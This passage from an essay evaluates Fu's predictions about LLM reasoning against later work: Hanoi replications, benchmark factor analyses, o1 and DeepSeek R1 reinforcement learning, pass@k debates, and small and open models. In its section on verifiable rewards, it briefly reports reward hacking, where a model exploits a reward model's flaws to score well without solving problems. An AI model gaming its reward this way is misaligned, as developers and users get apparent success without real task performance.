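In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and the largest towers but kept their conclusion. They replied that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of space. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

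An independent replication partly supports each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, to keep each answer short. It still failed at around eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and four seats, and struggled most with five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is, even though Fu's complexity-based prompting uses it as one.

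Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model and repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. If a model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

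pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ],

where k is the required lead. For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes cuts the risk of a wrong move from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

Relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough for this, so a long chain without mistakes can come from the system around a model as well as from the model's own strength. But the researchers had already divided the task into steps, and dividing a task into subproblems is a large part of what Fu means by complex reasoning.

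### One general ability or several?

If models that are good at reasoning are also good at everything else, almost any hard benchmark will separate strong models from weak ones. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. The research group Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

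Researchers can also calculate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor explains. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI puts it at about half. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In July 2026, Zhu found 74.5% on twelve benchmarks that include paid professional work, but that is a percentage of only the variation the benchmarks share. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but one factor dominates in each case.

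Part of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate strongly in a sample that mixes old and new models. In Zhu's data, the main factor closely follows release date. Its share fell to 59.6% when Zhu adjusted for date, although the sample was too small to be sure that the fall was real.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may make a model better at everything when it improves, and complex reasoning would be a natural candidate. Or models may have many separate abilities that improve together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate abilities in a weaker second factor. Anthropic's Claude models stand out on this factor because they were strong at carrying out tasks with software but not exceptional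 at advanced mathematics.

Krakauer followed scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval over time. Between March 2023 and March 2024, when Fu wrote the essay, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models, so a ranking by reasoning would have looked much like a ranking by knowledge or programming. After September 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, the share fell to 64%. Krakauer suggests that the ability to search deeply for a solution was becoming more distinct from broad recall, and groups GSM8K with MMLU as a test of recall. The later period has only four models, too few to confirm this. If Krakauer is right, developers could learn more about a model from difficult reasoning tests after 2024 than when Fu recommended them.

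Zhu's larger sample also suggests that a single score leaves out some information. When Zhu used the other benchmarks to predict scores on the tests of professional work, a simple average explained 77% of the variation and three separate factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with the methods that fitted the data best, but the average did better with another family of methods.

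## How well did the essay anticipate later reasoning models?

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, sixteen months after Fu's essay. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought better. The model's results improved with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question.

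The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three OpenAI models answered correctly in one attempt. GPT-4o was an ordinary chatbot model, and o1-preview was the first version of o1 that users could try. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
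| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

These results support Fu's claim about reasoning better than anything in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*. o1 beats GPT-4o by less than three points on MMLU, where it scores slightly below o1-preview, but by 65 points on AIME. GPT-4o's MMLU score left less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the difference, because o1 made 23% fewer errors than GPT-4o on MMLU, compared with 72% fewer on AIME and 87% fewer on MATH.

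OpenAI also had people compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. This resembles the remark about GPT-4 that Fu's essay starts from. But OpenAI had trained o1 to reason, so one would expect it to improve most on reasoning tests. We also can't tell from this comparison whether size matters, because OpenAI didn't disclose the size of either model.

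### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with much of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from a base model with 671 billion parameters using only reinforcement learning. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to a question in mathematics, programming or logic.
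2. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. It also checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
3. The program worked out how far each solution's reward lay above or below the average for the 16.
4. The training made above-average solutions more probable and below-average ones less probable. Limits on the size of each change kept the model from drifting too far at once.

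The score in the third step, called the advantage, is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the solution's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the model writes 16 correctly formatted solutions to the question about Claire's omelettes, and four of them give the right answer, 7 dozen. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The rarer a right solution is in its group, the more strongly the training reinforces it.

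DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it gave the most common of several answers. It also began writing much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not fine-tuned it on examples of this. The 62-point gain can't come from size, since the number of parameters stayed the same, but the method might have worked less well on a small base model.

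### Verifiable rewards instead of human preferences

DeepSeek's method is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether the model has earned its reward. In May 2023, Fu and colleagues had instead urged open-source developers to explore RLHF and build better base models. In a memo the following month, Fu recommended a larger reward model. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for R1-Zero, because the model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws and score well without solving the problem, which developers call reward hacking.

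DeepSeek did use preferences to turn R1-Zero's approach into a usable product. R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. It added rewards from learned preference models only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

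The two models' scores show that a model's answers can become much more popular without its reasoning improving much. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only two points more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges which answers are better, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%. So the extra training mostly improved a quality that Fu considered a poor guide to a model's strength. Fu was right that reinforcement learning had a lot more to offer, but RLHF was the wrong kind for reasoning. Researchers had already tested an alternative, rewarding correct answers, on GSM8K in 2022.

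By late 2025, verifiable rewards were the standard way to produce strong chain-of-thought reasoning, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). These rewards work only for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and competitive programming, so developers still need some kind of judge for other tasks.

Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, shows how a company now combines these methods. Microsoft pretrained a base model on 30 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 3.55 trillion containing more science, mathematics and code, much as Google had done with Minerva. It then used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. The rewards came from running code, AI judges or trained reward models. Microsoft merged the specialists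 by fine-tuning a single model on their outputs and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

Later reasoning models are trained in roughly the order Fu described, from pretraining through continued training to reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning no longer has to come before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped it for R1-Zero, and Microsoft started reinforcement learning on a model without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning.

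### Longer chains of thought

Fu anticipated the value of long reasoning chains in his work on prompting better than he anticipated verifiable rewards in his call for RLHF. Complexity-based prompting and voting both improve answers by using more computation per answer. ARC Prize, which tested o1 on its puzzle benchmark, said the model applies the older idea of "let's think step by step" during both training and use.

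In o1 and R1, however, the model learns to write the long chain itself. Fu's longest examples had about nine steps, and the 50 solutions in a vote were independent, so one solution could not correct a mistake in another. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens for one question, and later 65,536, which left room to find an error and start again. Its accuracy and the length of its solutions jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit. Voting over 64 solutions per problem still raised o1's score on AIME from 74% to 83%.

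But more steps are not always better. DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. Microsoft AI raised the maximum length during training from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, but also subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the share of attempts that solve the problem, so it discourages long responses to easy problems more than to hard ones.

Few-shot prompting, which was central to Fu's methods, has held up less well. DeepSeek found that it consistently lowered R1's performance and advises users to describe the problem and the form of answer they want, without giving examples.

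### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Fu describes fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this is also true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They gave each model k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. The models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

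For example, a base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). Training might raise its success rate to 50%, which makes it much more useful to someone who asks once but only raises pass@256 from 92% to nearly 100%. If training also makes the model's solutions more alike, some rare correct ones may disappear, which lowers pass@256.

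Lucky guesses could also explain the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. The base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although this check used only two AIME problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so it seems to have learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

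A reply from June 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, rejects pass@k as the measure. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which assesses the chain of thought as well as the answer, and concludes that the training does encourage correct reasoning. This is a fair objection to counting answers alone, but Yue and colleagues partly addressed it by reading the solutions.

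Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the ordinary method may get stuck. If all 16 solutions to a question are wrong, each one's reward equals the average, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is most likely to happen with the problems that would extend the model's abilities.

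To get round this, Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem and picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could do. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to these problems, then applied reinforcement learning, and ran this procedure three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

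This result supports Fu's view more than it contradicts it. Reinforcement learning alone left the limit roughly unchanged, and the improvement came after help from a teacher. But these experiments used fairly small models and modest training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would overtake the base model, and Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the limit.

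DeepSeek likewise says its base model has "substantial potential for complex reasoning". The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. But an ability that appears once in 200 attempts is almost useless to a user unless something can pick out the right attempt.

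### Small models catch up with GPT-3.5

Fu opened the essay by asking whether much smaller models could match GPT-3.5. They did, sooner than Fu expected. The best FlanT5 model reached 27% on GSM8K in December 2022, and Fu recalls in the thesis that it was then hard to imagine a 7-billion-parameter model passing 50% within two years. By the second half of 2023, such models were scoring about 90%.

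The improvement went beyond one benchmark. In the thesis, Yi 1.5, a 9-billion-parameter model from May 2024, scores 69.5% on MMLU and 72.4% on BigBench Hard, compared with 67.3% and 70.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo in the Hub. Leaked test questions, for which Fu sees strong evidence, may explain some of the improvement, but developers had also learned to train small models on far more text.

Reinforcement learning and distillation then further weakened the link between size and mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek released several smaller models trained on R1's solutions. In 2025, An, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. The result, POLARIS-4B, scored 81.2% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1, which has more than 150 times as many parameters. The difference is less than one question on a 15-question exam, and the tests may have differed,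 but the scores are in the same range.

An and colleagues trained the model for ten days on 32 GPUs, which is far less computing than pretraining a large model takes. They stress that the problems must suit the model's level. A 7-billion-parameter model gained little from problems that helped a smaller one, because it could already solve most of them. Fu had reached a similar rule from prompting, and the thesis recommends training stronger models on harder problems.

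These results don't show that small models match large ones in general. AIME is a narrow test, and Fu's FlanT5 experiments had shown how much other ability a model can lose when trained only for mathematics. Large models also helped produce some of the small ones. POLARIS-7B, for instance, started from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

### The forecast for LLaMA

Fu and colleagues predicted more specifically that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, an open model, could match GPT-3.5 if developers did supervised fine-tuning and RLHF properly. The prediction is hard to check because Meta soon replaced the model with Llama 2. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calls the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. Its base model solved 56.8% of GSM8K, well below GPT-3.5-turbo's 74.9%.

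An open model of about the predicted size overtook GPT-3.5 within a year. According to Fu's thesis, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in April 2024, scored 79.4% on MMLU and 76.6% on BigBench Hard, comfortably above GPT-3.5-turbo on both. But Meta had pretrained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, so the result supports the Hub's advice to build better base models more than the Hub's optimistic assessment of RLHF on LLaMA.

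Open models have since stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far behind each open model was by finding when a public closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

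Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore look somewhat better on public tests than they are. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

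### From reasoning to agents

Fu expected complex reasoning to turn language models into a platform for applications that work with tools and users. Strong reasoning was not enough to achieve this in DeepSeek's R1, which could not use a search engine or a calculator and was not much better at software engineering than the company's ordinary model. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because their tests take so long to run.

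Developers have since trained models directly for programming and tool use. Microsoft AI trained one specialist model for these tasks and another for science and mathematics. Its combined model solved 97.0% of AIME 2025 but only 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that practical tasks now leave more room to distinguish between models than school mathematics does.

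Fu had seen an early example of the difference between talking and acting. In the bargaining game described in the thesis, a Cohere chatbot model playing a seller rejected $10 but accepted $8. Fu came to think that a model's learning environment matters as much as the model itself, and that even a weak model might become strong with informative enough feedback.

### Fu's later outlook

The 2025 thesis ends with Fu's view of what would come next. The best score on MATH had risen from 42.5% to 91.1% in about a year, and Fu thought the benchmarks that had once separated models were almost no longer useful for telling them apart. Fu also thought the supply of text was nearly used up. Fu expected developers to find perhaps another 100 billion tokens here and there, but thought another 50 trillion would be extremely hard to obtain. Video could supply much more data, but did not yet seem to improve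 reasoning.

Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens are twice what Meta used for Llama 3, and Microsoft tried to exclude text written by AI. Fu may have underestimated how much usable text was left, although a doubling is still well short of a tenfold increase.

Fu saw the most promise in learning from feedback, whether from people, other AI systems or the environment. Fu's example was AlphaGo Zero, which became better at the board game Go than any human by playing against itself. Environmental feedback can come from a program that checks answers, so Fu's proposal is much closer to how DeepSeek trained R1 than the Hub's call for RLHF was. But it can't count as a prediction of reasoning models, because the thesis appeared after o1. Although its benchmark table stops in May 2024, its conclusion mentions that researchers were already turning to test-time compute.

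### Did the essay influence reasoning models?

There is no evidence that the essay influenced o1 or R1. Fu took the idea of a complexity threshold from OpenAI, so OpenAI already knew of it. DeepSeek builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers popularized in 2022, and on a reinforcement learning method that one of its own researchers proposed. The essay's clearest influence is on Fu's own thesis. The small reasoning model POLARIS shares part of the essay's title, but this may be a coincidence, since the model's name is an acronym for its training recipe.
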